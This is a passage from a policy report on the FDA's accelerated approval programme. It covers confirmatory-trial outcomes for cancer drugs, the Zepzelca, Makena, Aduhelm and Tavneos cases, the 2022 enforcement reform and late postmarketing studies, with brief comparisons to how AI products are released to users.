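**The patients understood the risk, at least in part.** Many activists knew the science well, and under the plan for the parallel track, a national panel that included people with AIDS would approve what patients were told. Other patients knew much less, and in 1989 a leader of a gay doctors' group warned that people could not choose intelligently among untested drugs. Ordinary AI users are in an even worse position, because they have no doctor to explain the risks and are sometimes not told that the product has changed, as happened in April 2025.

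AIDS activists helped to design the drug studies. They negotiated who could receive ddI and later influenced what trials measured. AI users supply ratings and conversations, but they seldom have any say in what a company tests or when it must stop. Volunteers who comment on a model before launch have a role closer to that of the activists, though the company still decides what to do with their comments.

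Only the first two features became conditions of the 1992 rule, and in a weaker form. A disease had to be serious but not necessarily fatal, and a drug had to improve on existing treatments, which might already be good. The rule did not require patients to have asked for the risk or helped plan the research. Commenters proposed a boxed warning that a drug's benefit was still unproven, but the FDA declined to make the warning mandatory for every drug approved under the rule. In 1989, the consumer advocate William Schultz had predicted that companies and patients would demand for other diseases whatever the agency allowed for AIDS. The new rule let cancer patients receive drugs on the terms that AIDS activists had won, even if those patients had taken no part in setting them.

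## Cancer drugs and what their confirmatory trials found

The FDA created accelerated approval in response to AIDS, but most of the drugs approved through it since then treat cancer. The agency approves a drug for a particular use, such as treating melanoma that has spread. One drug can therefore have several approvals, and a trial may support one and undermine another.

### How many uses helped patients

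Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, identified 129 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2013 and 2023. They focused on the 46 from 2013 to 2017, because the makers of those drugs had had more than five years to finish their trials. For each use, they recorded both whether a confirmatory trial had shown longer survival or better quality of life and what the FDA had decided.

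| Result of the confirmatory trial | Uses | Status with the FDA | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 (43%) | Regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Neither | 19 (41%) | Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| No result yet | 7 (15%) | Still under accelerated approval | 7 (15%) |

The FDA gave regular approval to 29 uses, but there was evidence for only 20 that patients lived longer or better, so at least nine gained regular approval without it.

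Of the 39 uses with a result, 20 helped patients and 19 did not. Another seven are unfinished, and depending on how they turn out, the success rate will end up between 43% and 59%. Many headlines said that most of these drugs had failed. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* collects several, including one that said Americans were paying billions for drugs that don't work. The failure rate usually cited, 57%, counts the seven unfinished cases as failures.

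Some of the 19 drugs with negative results may still have helped patients. If patients in a trial's comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, survival in the two groups becomes more similar, and the trial can miss a real benefit. But the count could also make the drugs look better than they are. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes that Liu and his co-authors relied on published results, which may overstate how well drugs work.

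The unfinished trials are a sign that the drugs may not help much. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022 and later converted to regular approval. Conversion took a median of 2.15 years for drugs that lengthened life and 3.70 years for the rest. It took 2.29 years for drugs that improved quality of life and 4.22 years for the rest. This may be partly because large benefits show up sooner in a trial. Whatever the cause, patients spend longer taking unproven drugs when those drugs turn out to help less.

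Doctors could have predicted some of the delays. Drugs that scored poorly on a European scale of clinical benefit when they first went on sale took a median of 3.81 years to convert from accelerated to regular approval, compared with 2.37 years for the others. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning also took longer.

### Why a smaller tumour may not mean a longer life

For many cancer drugs, the FDA never stops relying on surrogate endpoints. Liu and colleagues found 48 uses from 2013 to 2023 that the FDA had converted to regular approval. It based only 19 of these conversions on longer survival and 21 on *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. It based another seven on tumour shrinkage, the usual evidence for early approval, and made the last one despite a negative trial.

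Doctors usually report shrinkage as a *response rate*, the share of patients whose tumours shrink substantially or disappear. Tumours rarely shrink on their own, so researchers can attribute the shrinkage to the drug without a comparison group and get a result within months. In 70 of the 102 uses that Tibau and colleagues studied, the original trial had no comparison group. The median number of patients was 143.

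But tumour shrinkage doesn't measure what else the drug does to the patient. Side effects may kill some people and force others to stop treatment, sometimes because the maker never worked out the best dose. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* gives the example of olaparib. The FDA approved it in December 2014 for some patients with ovarian cancer, after a trial in which all 137 patients took the drug and enough of their tumours shrank to satisfy the agency. A later trial randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy and found that olaparib had a negative effect on survival. The company then withdrew the drug for that use.

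Across cancer trials, response rate and progression-free survival are only weakly to moderately associated with how long or how well patients live (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, 2025). Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, wants to see several measures "pointed in the right direction" (AACR, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 2024).

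The FDA has reasons for accepting surrogates. People live with some cancers for so long that a survival trial might take a decade, and other cancers are too rare for a large randomised trial. In such cases, the FDA sometimes grants even traditional approval based on lasting tumour shrinkage. A smaller tumour may also make a patient feel better without extending their life, but of the 102 confirmatory trials in Tibau's study, only 35 reported on quality of life and only 14 found an improvement.

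A confirmatory trial may also involve different patients from those who first took the drug. In 30 of the 48 conversions, regular approval was for a different use than accelerated approval, often treatment at an earlier stage of the disease. Companies choose earlier stages partly because it is hard to recruit patients for a trial of the original use once the drug is on sale. But a drug that works at an earlier stage may not help people whose cancer has come back.

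### Zepzelca from approval to withdrawal

That is what happened with Zepzelca (lurbinectedin), a drug for small cell lung cancer, which spreads quickly and often returns after the first treatment. That treatment usually includes platinum-based chemotherapy, and in June 2020 the FDA approved Zepzelca for patients whose cancer had spread and had grown during or after it. The ASCO Post's *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Lurbinectedin for Metastatic SCLC* describes the supporting trial, in which all 105 patients took the drug and researchers measured how their tumours responded.

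Six months later, the first confirmatory trial, ATLANTIS, failed, according to Endpoints News' *FDA explains why it won't pull Jazz's accelerated approval*. The trial combined a lower dose of Zepzelca with another chemotherapy drug, and patients given the combination lived no longer than those on the treatment their doctors chose. In March 2021 the law firm Foley Hoag asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, according to FDAnews' *FDA Turns Down Withdrawal Petition for Lung Cancer Drug Approval*.

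The FDA refused in 2022. It argued that the lower dose might explain the failure and that these patients still needed more treatments. It wrote that a failed trial "does not necessarily mean that the drug is not effective". That was a fair reading of ATLANTIS, but the difference in dose was visible from the start. BioSpace's *FDA Keeps Jazz's SCLC Treatment on the Market Despite Failed Confirmatory Trial* dates the launch of ATLANTIS to 2015, five years before Zepzelca went on sale at a different dose. LAGOON, a trial of the approved dose, started only in late 2021.

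LAGOON randomly assigned 724 patients to three groups. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells Zepzelca in the United States, announced the results that June:

| | Zepzelca alone, approved dose | Lower dose of Zepzelca with irinotecan | Older chemotherapy (topotecan or irinotecan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 240 | 242 | 242 |
| Median survival | 8.7 months | 10.9 months | 10.7 months |
| Median survival, cancer in the brain or spinal cord | 7.1 months | 10.5 months | 10.3 months |
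| Median survival, all other patients | 9.6 months | 11.1 months | 10.7 months |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 35% | 63% | 64% |

In LAGOON, the estimated risk of death was 19% higher with Zepzelca alone than with older chemotherapy. Chance could account for the difference, because the results are compatible with anything from a 4% lower risk to a 48% higher one. The trial gave no evidence that Zepzelca helped patients live longer.

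Jazz pointed out that LAGOON, unlike the original trial, included patients whose cancer had reached the brain or spinal cord. Zepzelca did worst in that group, although results from small groups within a trial are often misleading. Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga, Jazz and PharmaMar lung cancer drug* reported that patients without such spread also lived longer on the older chemotherapy.

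Side effects make the results harder to judge. Someone with less than a year to live might sensibly accept a somewhat shorter life for a much lower chance of severe side effects. But a patient who took Zepzelca in 2021 could not make that choice knowingly, because nobody had yet compared the approved dose with older chemotherapy.

In August 2026 Jazz said it planned to ask the FDA to remove previously treated small cell lung cancer from Zepzelca's label, and the agency withdrew the approval for that use on 30 September (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). By then the drug had been on sale for relapsed patients for more than six years. About 30,000 Americans develop small cell lung cancer each year, or about 190,000 over that period. The patients exposed under this approval were those whose cancer came back, who were well enough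 for more treatment and whose doctors chose Zepzelca.

Later patients gained in two ways. People who relapse now will no longer take Zepzelca in the belief that it may be better than chemotherapy, and people at an earlier stage have a new treatment. In a second trial, IMforte, 483 patients whose cancer had not grown after their first chemotherapy received the immunotherapy Tecentriq, either alone or with Zepzelca. Adding Zepzelca reduced the risk of death by 27%. The FDA (2025) approved the combination that October based on this trial.

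All of this knowledge came from about 1,200 people in two randomised trials. Patients who took Zepzelca on an ordinary prescription ran the same risk without contributing to either result. Income from early sales may have helped Jazz pay for research, but researchers could have run both trials before the drug went on sale. It also matters which patients a confirmatory trial includes. If the FDA had accepted IMforte alone as proof that Zepzelca worked, relapsed patients might still be taking it.

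### What waiting would have cost melanoma patients

For other drugs, many people would have lost years of life by waiting. Naci and colleagues estimated how many years, using records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. They counted patients who took a cancer drug for any of 90 uses between its accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020 if the FDA had not yet decided. Without accelerated approval, these patients would have had to wait. The researchers used trial results to estimate how much longer the patients lived than they would have on the older treatments, then added up the gains.

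About 21,700 of the patients had melanoma, a skin cancer. They gained a total of roughly 35,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of 1.6 years each. Around 30,000 of those years came from nivolumab, an immunotherapy that later trials showed to lengthen life. If the FDA had made everyone wait for those trials, the patients would have lost that time.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Nivolumab had three early approvals for melanoma, and Naci and colleagues assumed that everyone took it under the approval with the largest survival gain. On the other hand, they stopped counting at the end of 2022, when some patients were still alive, and they left out everyone too young for Medicare.

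In the worst case for Zepzelca, the two-month difference in LAGOON was real. On the kind of survival curve that Naci and colleagues used, that would mean an average loss of about 2.9 months per patient. About 145,000 people would then have had to take Zepzelca to cancel out the gain from early access in melanoma. That is more than three-quarters of all Americans who developed small cell lung cancer during the six years, and the real number of users was almost certainly far smaller.

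Melanoma was exceptional, however, as the figures for other cancers show:

| Cancer | Medicare patients with early access | Years of life gained | Average gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | 19 months |
| Lung | 30,501 | 22,286 | 9 months |
| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | 5 months |
| Breast | 31,245 | 1,648 | Less than 3 weeks |
| All others | 75,812 | 9,106 | 6 weeks |
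| Total | 178,708 | 76,164 | 5 months |

Three of the 90 uses, nivolumab for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the total gain. Four uses shortened lives. Naci and colleagues counted 41 others as producing no gain, in some cases because nobody had measured survival. But they also counted small gains that could have been due to chance, and they did not count side effects.

An industry-sponsored study put the total much higher, at 263,000 years, partly because Naci and colleagues covered only Medicare patients. The industry study also left out 47% of the eligible approvals and accepted evidence from studies without random assignment, so its total is less reliable.

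These patients gained an average of five months, so early access was worthwhile for them as a group and was not exploration. But a woman with breast cancer could expect to gain less than three weeks, and would have to weigh any side effects against that.

### Are failures the price of speed?

Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer work for many years, defended accelerated approval on several grounds. The simplest was that a good programme must have some failures, because if every drug passed its confirmatory trial, the agency would be approving drugs too cautiously (Citeline, *FDA "Regulatory Flexibility" On Accelerated Approval Must Result In Some Withdrawals*).

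He was right about that. An agency that approved only certain successes would have kept nivolumab from melanoma patients while it waited. But his argument applies equally well to a failure rate of 10% or 90%, so the gains from the successes have to be weighed against the losses from the failures. The gains in years of life have been much larger than the losses, but they have been poor value for money. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, while US analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 reasonable for a year in good health. The cost per year of life gained was only about $26,000 for melanoma but $4.5 million for breast cancer.

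The losses also depend on how long a failed drug stays on sale, which is separate from how quickly the FDA approved it. Among the breast cancer uses, a decision took an average of 36 months for those that did not lengthen life, compared with 16 months for those that did. Slow follow-up therefore left many more patients on the less useful drugs. By 2020, about a quarter of the Medicare patients with early access were taking a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. However, Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for uses approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017.

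As its main evidence for the programme, the FDA says that patients have received life-saving cancer drugs a median of 3.1 years earlier than they otherwise would have. Some of those drugs transformed treatment. Naci and colleagues cite imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia, and *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* cites pembrolizumab and trastuzumab deruxtecan, which are now essential for several cancers.

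The 3.1 years probably overstates the head start for the drugs that matter most. It matches the median time between early and regular approval in Tibau's study, which included many drugs that had not been shown to lengthen life. For drugs that had been shown to do so, the median was 2.15 years. Without early sales, trials might also have enrolled patients faster, though some small companies might have run out of money before finishing them.

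*FDA's Pazdur Challenges Attack on Accelerated Approval Program* (Wechsler, 2021) reports that Pazdur also argued that the FDA had removed relatively few of these drugs. Of 166 cancer uses that the FDA approved early between 1992 and 2022, only 30 had been withdrawn by August 2024. But a low number is reassuring only if the agency removes drugs that don't help, and two-thirds of the conversions in Tibau's study came without evidence of longer survival.

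He replied to critics of failed trials that the trial was sometimes at fault. According to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval Is Under Attack*, he believed some immunotherapies failed because their trials were poorly designed, while similar drugs from competitors succeeded against the same cancers. The FDA may therefore leave a drug on sale after a failed trial if patients still need it and there is a plausible explanation for the failure. People in the field call these "dangling" approvals. The Cancer Letter's *We ask FDA to explain "dangling" accelerated approvals* describes a three-day meeting at which the agency's outside advisers reviewed several of them.

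Zepzelca was a dangling approval, and its second trial gave no more support for treating relapsed patients than the first. Allowing a second trial meant that patients kept taking the drug for more than five years after ATLANTIS failed, though one case can't show how often a second trial is worth allowing. During that time, in late 2025, the FDA gave traditional approval to a rival drug, Imdelltra, for previously treated patients, which weakened the argument that they had no alternative.

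The best defence of accelerated approval, then, is that a few of the drugs have greatly extended the lives of the early patients themselves. This does little to support releasing a product so that its users will reveal its faults. The evidence of which cancer drugs worked came from trials with a few hundred patients, not from hundreds of thousands of prescriptions.

Like people with AIDS in the 1980s, patients with advanced cancer may die before a trial ends, and many would accept an uncertain drug. But Naci and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which many patients strongly wanted certainty that a drug would help them live longer, and some were willing to wait for it. Early approval lets each patient decide, but only if the patient knows the drug is unproven. The FDA requires labels to state that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial, but Naci and colleagues argue that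 labels often fail to make clear how uncertain the benefit is.

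## Late and failed studies: how US duties are enforced

Accelerated approval depends on a confirmatory trial and then a decision by the FDA, which together can take many years. The maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, completed its trial and the drug failed, but the FDA took another four years to remove it from the market. The maker of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, stopped its trial before anyone knew whether the drug worked.

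### Makena's twelve years on sale

In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone, for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. In the main trial, which enrolled 463 women, about 37% of those on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA treated this as an early sign of benefit, because the purpose of treatment is a healthier baby and the trial was too small to show that. The rate in the placebo group was unusually high, which may have made the drug look better than it was.

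The company therefore had to complete a larger trial, PROLONG, which had started in late 2009. It took nine years to enrol about 1,700 women. Once Makena was on sale and specialists were recommending it, few American women would accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo, so the company recruited most participants abroad, mainly in Russia and Ukraine. The trial failed. Of the women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. Among the babies, 5.6% in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group died or had serious complications.

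| Date | Step | Time since the results |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | The company announces that PROLONG has failed | |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal | 7 months |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing | 19 months |
| August 2021 | The FDA agrees to hold a hearing | 29 months |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place, and advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal | 43 months |
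| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and its generic copies | 49 months |

Slow recruitment accounts for most of the eight-year wait for results. Part of the delay afterwards came from a real dispute over whether PROLONG could have missed a benefit for women at high risk. The company argued that it could have, because women in PROLONG had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women in the earlier trial. The risk was in fact lower, but FDA staff found no benefit among the roughly 390 American participants or in higher-risk groups. Seven advisers still wanted to keep the only approved drug for this purpose on sale while the company ran another trial.

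The rest of the delay was procedural. The 1992 rule provided for faster withdrawal than usual but still let a company demand a hearing. The FDA took ten months to grant one for Makena and another fourteen to hold it. Going from proposal to final decision took thirty months, and the company could sell the drug throughout. The FDA could have moved faster, since in 2010 and 2011 it took eleven months to complete the same process for Avastin's use in breast cancer, even though the maker contested the withdrawal.

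Withdrawal is much quicker when the drug's maker agrees to it. Jazz agreed to withdraw Zepzelca, and the withdrawal took about four months from the second trial's results.

### Aduhelm's unfinished trial

Biogen tested Aduhelm, an antibody that clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, in two large trials of the same design. It stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. The company then analysed the fuller data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but that those in the other trial had not benefited. In November 2020 the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

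The FDA still granted aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021, using the reduction in amyloid as a surrogate endpoint. It had not asked its advisers about that basis, and three of them resigned. Supporters pointed out that Alzheimer's is fatal and that patients had no drug to slow it. Critics replied that earlier drugs had lowered amyloid without helping anyone. Their more basic objection was that Biogen did not need a surrogate, because it already had clinical results from two trials, and these conflicted. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though most noticed no symptoms.

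The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish a confirmatory trial of its Alzheimer's drug and until February 2030 to report the results, almost nine years after approval. Alzheimer's progresses slowly, so the trial had to take several years, but this deadline would have allowed Biogen to sell the drug for most of a decade before the trial showed whether it helped patients. Biogen said it would finish sooner and started the trial in 2022, hoping for results around 2026.

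Medicare limited patients' exposure to Aduhelm far more than the FDA had. In April 2022 it decided to pay for the drug only for patients in a randomised trial, and sales never passed a few million dollars a year. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would give up the drug and end the trial. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness and that it wanted to concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments, including Leqembi, a similar antibody that had modestly slowed patients' decline.

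Leqembi's success makes it more plausible that Aduhelm helped some people, but nobody will find out from the trial the FDA ordered. The patients who joined it accepted the risks of an experimental treatment and the chance of a placebo, but the trial never produced a result. Medicare's decision had left Biogen with few sales to protect, which removed its reason to delay the trial but also much of its reason to finish it.

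### Why promised studies slip

Recruitment is the most obvious difficulty, since patients can get the drug without joining a trial. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, which covers the year to September 2024, cites trouble enrolling patients for a drug already on sale as an example of an unexpected delay, although by then it was predictable. Companies can recruit in countries where the drug is not available, as Makena's maker did, but they then have to answer the objection that the patients were different.

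A maker can also profit from delay. Suppose an unproven drug brings in $400 million a year and has an even chance of failing its trial, which would end sales. Delaying the result by a year then adds $200 million in expected sales. The public pays much of the cost of such drugs. *Cancer Drugs Speed to Accelerated Approvals, Then Hit the Brakes* (Wonsettler, 2024) reports that Medicare spent at least $569 million between 2017 and 2019 on ten uses of cancer drugs that had not lengthened life in trials.

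A successful study also brings rewards, including permanent approval and often a wider market, so a company confident in its drug has good reason to finish quickly. Companies that doubt their drugs are the most tempted to delay, which may be one reason the less useful cancer drugs in Tibau's study took longer to convert to regular approval.

Anjali Deshmukh and two colleagues studied the timing of confirmatory trials and concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline*. The FDA's strongest penalty for a late confirmatory trial is to withdraw the drug, which punishes both the company and patients who may be benefiting from it. Those patients can write to the agency and speak at hearings, but people harmed by the drug often don't know they were, and people who would have done better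 on another treatment almost never know that.

Enforcement also takes staff. In November 2026 the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs and was still recovering from a mass departure the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

### The reform of December 2022

Congress changed the rules in a spending law signed on 29 December 2022. The table compares each change with the two cases.

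| Change | Effect it might have had on Makena or Aduhelm |
|---|---|
| The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards | None for Makena, whose trial had already started. Biogen might have had to start Aduhelm's trial about a year earlier |
| The FDA must set the conditions of the trial by the date of approval, and these may include enrolment targets and a completion date | Targets could have exposed Makena's slow recruitment sooner. Aduhelm already had a completion date, but a distant one |
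| Companies must report progress about every six months, where they previously reported once a year | Little, since both companies' progress was already fairly well known |
| A company facing withdrawal gets notice, a chance to reply and appeal in writing, and a meeting with the head of the FDA or a deputy, in place of a formal hearing | Could have saved much of the thirty months between the proposal to withdraw Makena and the decision |
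| Failing to pursue the trial diligently, or to report on time, becomes a prohibited act, which exposes a company to court action | None for Makena, whose maker finished its trial, and probably none for Aduhelm, whose maker gave up the drug |

The requirement to start early is the most important change for recruitment, because before approval the trial is the main way for patients to get the drug. But a trial could count as "under way" with ten patients or a thousand. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA said it would generally expect enrolment to have begun, the completion date to be reasonable and the company's plans to make timely completion likely. A trial can meet that standard before recruiting most of its patients, as PROLONG would have done in 2011.

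The reform does not make a company finish a trial of a drug it no longer wants to sell, and it does not change what a company earns while a trial is running.

### How the FDA has used the new powers

Two months after the reform, Lupkin (2023) reported in *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* that the agency had yet to show how it would use its new powers. The clearest early example came in March 2024, when the FDA refused to approve odronextamab, a treatment for two kinds of lymphoma. Its maker, Regeneron, said the only obstacle was the state of enrolment in the confirmatory trials. The refusal put pressure on the company when it had the most to gain from complying. It also kept the drug from patients whose lymphoma had returned after other treatments, some of whom might have benefited.

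The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. In its confirmatory trial, more patients died on Pepaxto than on the comparison treatment. The agency proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made it final in February 2024. This was an easier case than Makena because the maker had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so no American patients would lose access. The FDA has not yet used the procedure on a popular drug whose maker is determined to keep selling it.

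Some confirmatory trials now start enrolling patients before the drug is approved. In November 2026 the FDA granted accelerated approval to an injected form of amivantamab for head and neck cancer that had returned or spread after two other kinds of treatment. Tumours had shrunk in 42% of patients, and the confirmatory trial was already under way, according to OncLive's *November Roundup of FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026).

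The practice was not universal in the reform's first two years. In September 2024, companies had 113 outstanding studies required under accelerated approval, and 32 of these had not yet enrolled anyone. Some of the 32 may date from before the reform, and one approval can require several studies, so the number of times the FDA did not use its new power may be lower. There is little public record of court action against companies that neglect their trials.

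### How many studies are late

Published figures on follow-up range from alarming to reassuring, mainly because they cover different sets of studies. Deshmukh and her colleagues examined confirmatory trials for drugs that the FDA approved early between 2012 and July 2021. The FDA's annual figures cover every *postmarketing requirement*, meaning any study that the agency requires after a product is on sale. These include safety studies and tests in children as well as confirmatory trials. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes research by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues on trials attached to newly approved drugs. The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* follows duties that were already open in 2007.

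| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmatory cancer trials completed or due by September 2021 | 39 of 84 late (46%) |
| Confirmatory trials for other diseases, completed or due by September 2021 | 15 of 16 late |
| Open duties under accelerated approval, September 2024 | 19 of 113 behind schedule (17%) |
| All open postmarketing requirements, September 2024 | 489 of 1,636 behind schedule (30%) |
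| Trials attached to drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 | 76 of 88 completed by the end of 2023 (86%) |
| Duties already open in September 2007, as of late 2024 | 1,602 of 1,636 closed (98%) |

The 46% figure measures lateness and the 86% figure measures completion, so a trial that finishes late can count toward both. Of the 54 late trials in Deshmukh's study, 27 had finished, typically a year after their deadline. That delay matters to patients taking the drug, even if the trial is eventually completed.

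Siebert's 88 trials are also a small and varied group, covering 59 drugs and including trials that companies had merely agreed to run as well as those the FDA had ordered under several different laws. The FDA has issued about 300 postmarketing requirements a year since 2018, though many of these are not clinical trials. Trials of a drug approved in 2022 had less than two years to finish before Siebert's cut-off, so a completion rate of 86% suggests that many of the trials were short or already running at approval. The study is good evidence that companies often finish the trials they start, but it is little help in predicting whether a large confirmatory trial will finish on time. Siebert and his colleagues also found that companies had published the results of 67 of the 76 completed trials, and they warned that delays can come from scientific complexity or recruitment as well as from companies'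 decisions.

New studies that have had little time to fall behind help raise the FDA's figure of 70% on schedule. For 220 of the 252 requirements that the agency issued in the year to September 2024, the study had not started and was not yet due to start. The agency also counts a study as on schedule once the final report is in, even if the report came late. But except for studies in children, the FDA measures progress against the original timetable even after agreeing that a company needs longer, which lowers the figure.

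Following one year's requirements over time avoids some of these problems. Of the 316 that the FDA issued in the year to September 2018, companies had fulfilled 112 by September 2024 and were behind on 75. The FDA had released them from another 64. The remaining 65 were still open but not counted as late.

A "closed" duty may not have been fulfilled, because the FDA also closes duties by releasing companies from them. It does this if the study is no longer feasible or useful, or if the company has formally withdrawn the product. Of the 1,525 old duties that the FDA's drug centre lists as closed, companies were released from 406 without fulfilling them. A trial like Aduhelm's, which ended when the product was discontinued, can therefore come off the list of open duties without producing an answer.

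In the year to September 2024, companies failed to submit 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due. The public also gets these totals late. They were nineteen months old when *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) covered them in April 2026.

More recently, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 confirmatory studies that were overdue in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. To gauge how many people this affected, they estimated how many Americans had the exact condition for which the FDA had approved each drug. For drugs other than those for infectious diseases, the estimates ranged from about 334 people with a rare sarcoma to between 33,700 and 36,500 with a type of lung cancer. These estimates include everyone who could take the drugs, and the number who did is probably smaller.

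The delays may be getting shorter. Deshmukh and her colleagues also found 24 unfinished late trials in September 2021, which were overdue by a median of 1.8 years. In January 2026 the median was about 4.6 months, although seven studies were more than a year late and one was almost five years late. The two teams used different samples, and a trial drops off the list if the company withdraws the drug, so the whole decrease cannot be credited to the reform.

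Confirmatory trials get more attention than the other studies the FDA orders. In September 2024, 25% of open safety studies and 41% of open studies in children were behind schedule, compared with 17% of studies required under accelerated approval. A KFF Health News analysis of FDA records on drugs and medical devices, published in September 2026, found hundreds of studies behind schedule (Hilzenrath 2026, *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*). Hilzenrath's main example was the drug Tavneos.

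### Tavneos and the missing safety study

Tavneos treats a group of rare diseases in which the immune system inflames small blood vessels. The FDA gave it ordinary approval, not accelerated approval, in October 2021, after a trial that measured remission, which is a clinical result rather than a surrogate. The approval letter imposed follow-up duties under section 505(o), the agency's general power to order safety studies. Tavneos is therefore a case of a late safety study, not a late confirmatory trial.

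FDA reviewers had identified liver damage as a key risk before approval but had limited safety data, so the agency ordered a study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that only 21 had enrolled by the autumn of 2025. At the average pace since approval, enrolling all 300 would take about 57 years. The drug's maker, Amgen (2026), said that more than 8,000 Americans had taken it by July 2026.

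A group of 21 patients is too small to reliably reveal a drug's rarer harms. If a drug seriously injures the liver of one patient in a hundred, a group of 21 people taking it has only a 19% chance of including a case, while a group of 300 has a 95% chance. For an injury that affects one in a thousand, even a group of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a case, so reports from ordinary use become essential.

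Those reports did reveal serious harm. An FDA (2026) safety warning describes 76 cases of liver injury up to October 2024, including 54 hospitalizations and eight deaths. The agency judged that Tavneos possibly caused 72 of the cases and probably caused the other four. Seven patients had a condition that destroys the bile ducts, which nobody had expected when the FDA approved the drug. Learning by deployment worked in this respect, since a trial of ordinary size might well have missed such a rare complication.

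But the reports cannot show how often Tavneos causes liver injury. Sixty-six of the 76 cases came from Japan and only five from the United States, although more than 8,000 patients in each country have taken the drug. Japanese patients may be more vulnerable, or their doctors may test and report more thoroughly. A study that tested every participant's liver on the same schedule would have helped distinguish these explanations if it included enough patients of Japanese descent. In the cases with known dates, the injury typically appeared about 46 days after treatment began, so the study could have started producing useful evidence soon after enrolment.

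The study was also meant to collect evidence on whether Tavneos works, which has since become the main dispute. In a Federal Register (2026) notice that April, the FDA gave its account of the original trial of 331 patients. The first analysis, in November 2019, found no statistically significant advantage after a year (*p* = 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05). Staff at ChemoCentryx, the drug's developer, then looked at which patients had received it and chose nine cases for an expert to judge again. Five patients on Tavneos moved into the "sustained remission" group, and the result became significant (*p* = 0.01). The company did not tell the FDA about the first analysis. The agency learned of it in 2025 from an expert report in a shareholder lawsuit.

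Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts but maintained that the changes corrected errors. It also commissioned a new review from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, whose experts found results broadly similar to those in the application. The FDA replies that no new review can repair the trial, because repeated analysis of the same data raises the chance of a false positive. In the first analysis, the trial failed to show a benefit by the standard set in advance, though this does not prove that Tavneos is useless. A study of 300 new patients could have provided evidence that did not depend on the five disputed judgements.

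The FDA asked Amgen more than once to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily, according to Tablets & Capsules' *FDA Flags Liver Injuries, Deaths Possibly Linked to Amgen's Vasculitis Drug*. Amgen refused, and in April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the drug. The faster procedure of 2022 does not apply because Tavneos had ordinary approval. Amgen has asked for a hearing. The drug earned $459 million in 2025, 62% more than the year before, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA warns of drug-induced liver injury risk with Amgen's Tavneos after deaths*.

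The European Union formally reversed its authorisation of Tavneos in August 2026, according to *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026). In the United States, the drug was still on sale in late July, and Amgen expected that a final decision could take "months or longer".

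## European conditional authorisation

An American accelerated approval stays in force until the FDA or the company ends it, and Makena remained on sale for four years after its trial failed. The European Union's counterpart, *conditional marketing authorisation*, lasts one year, and a company must apply for renewal to keep selling its drug. This rule could prevent such delays, because the authorisation expires unless it is renewed. But European regulators have refused very few renewals, and one drug stayed on sale for more than ten years without confirmation that it worked.

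### The four conditions and the yearly renewal

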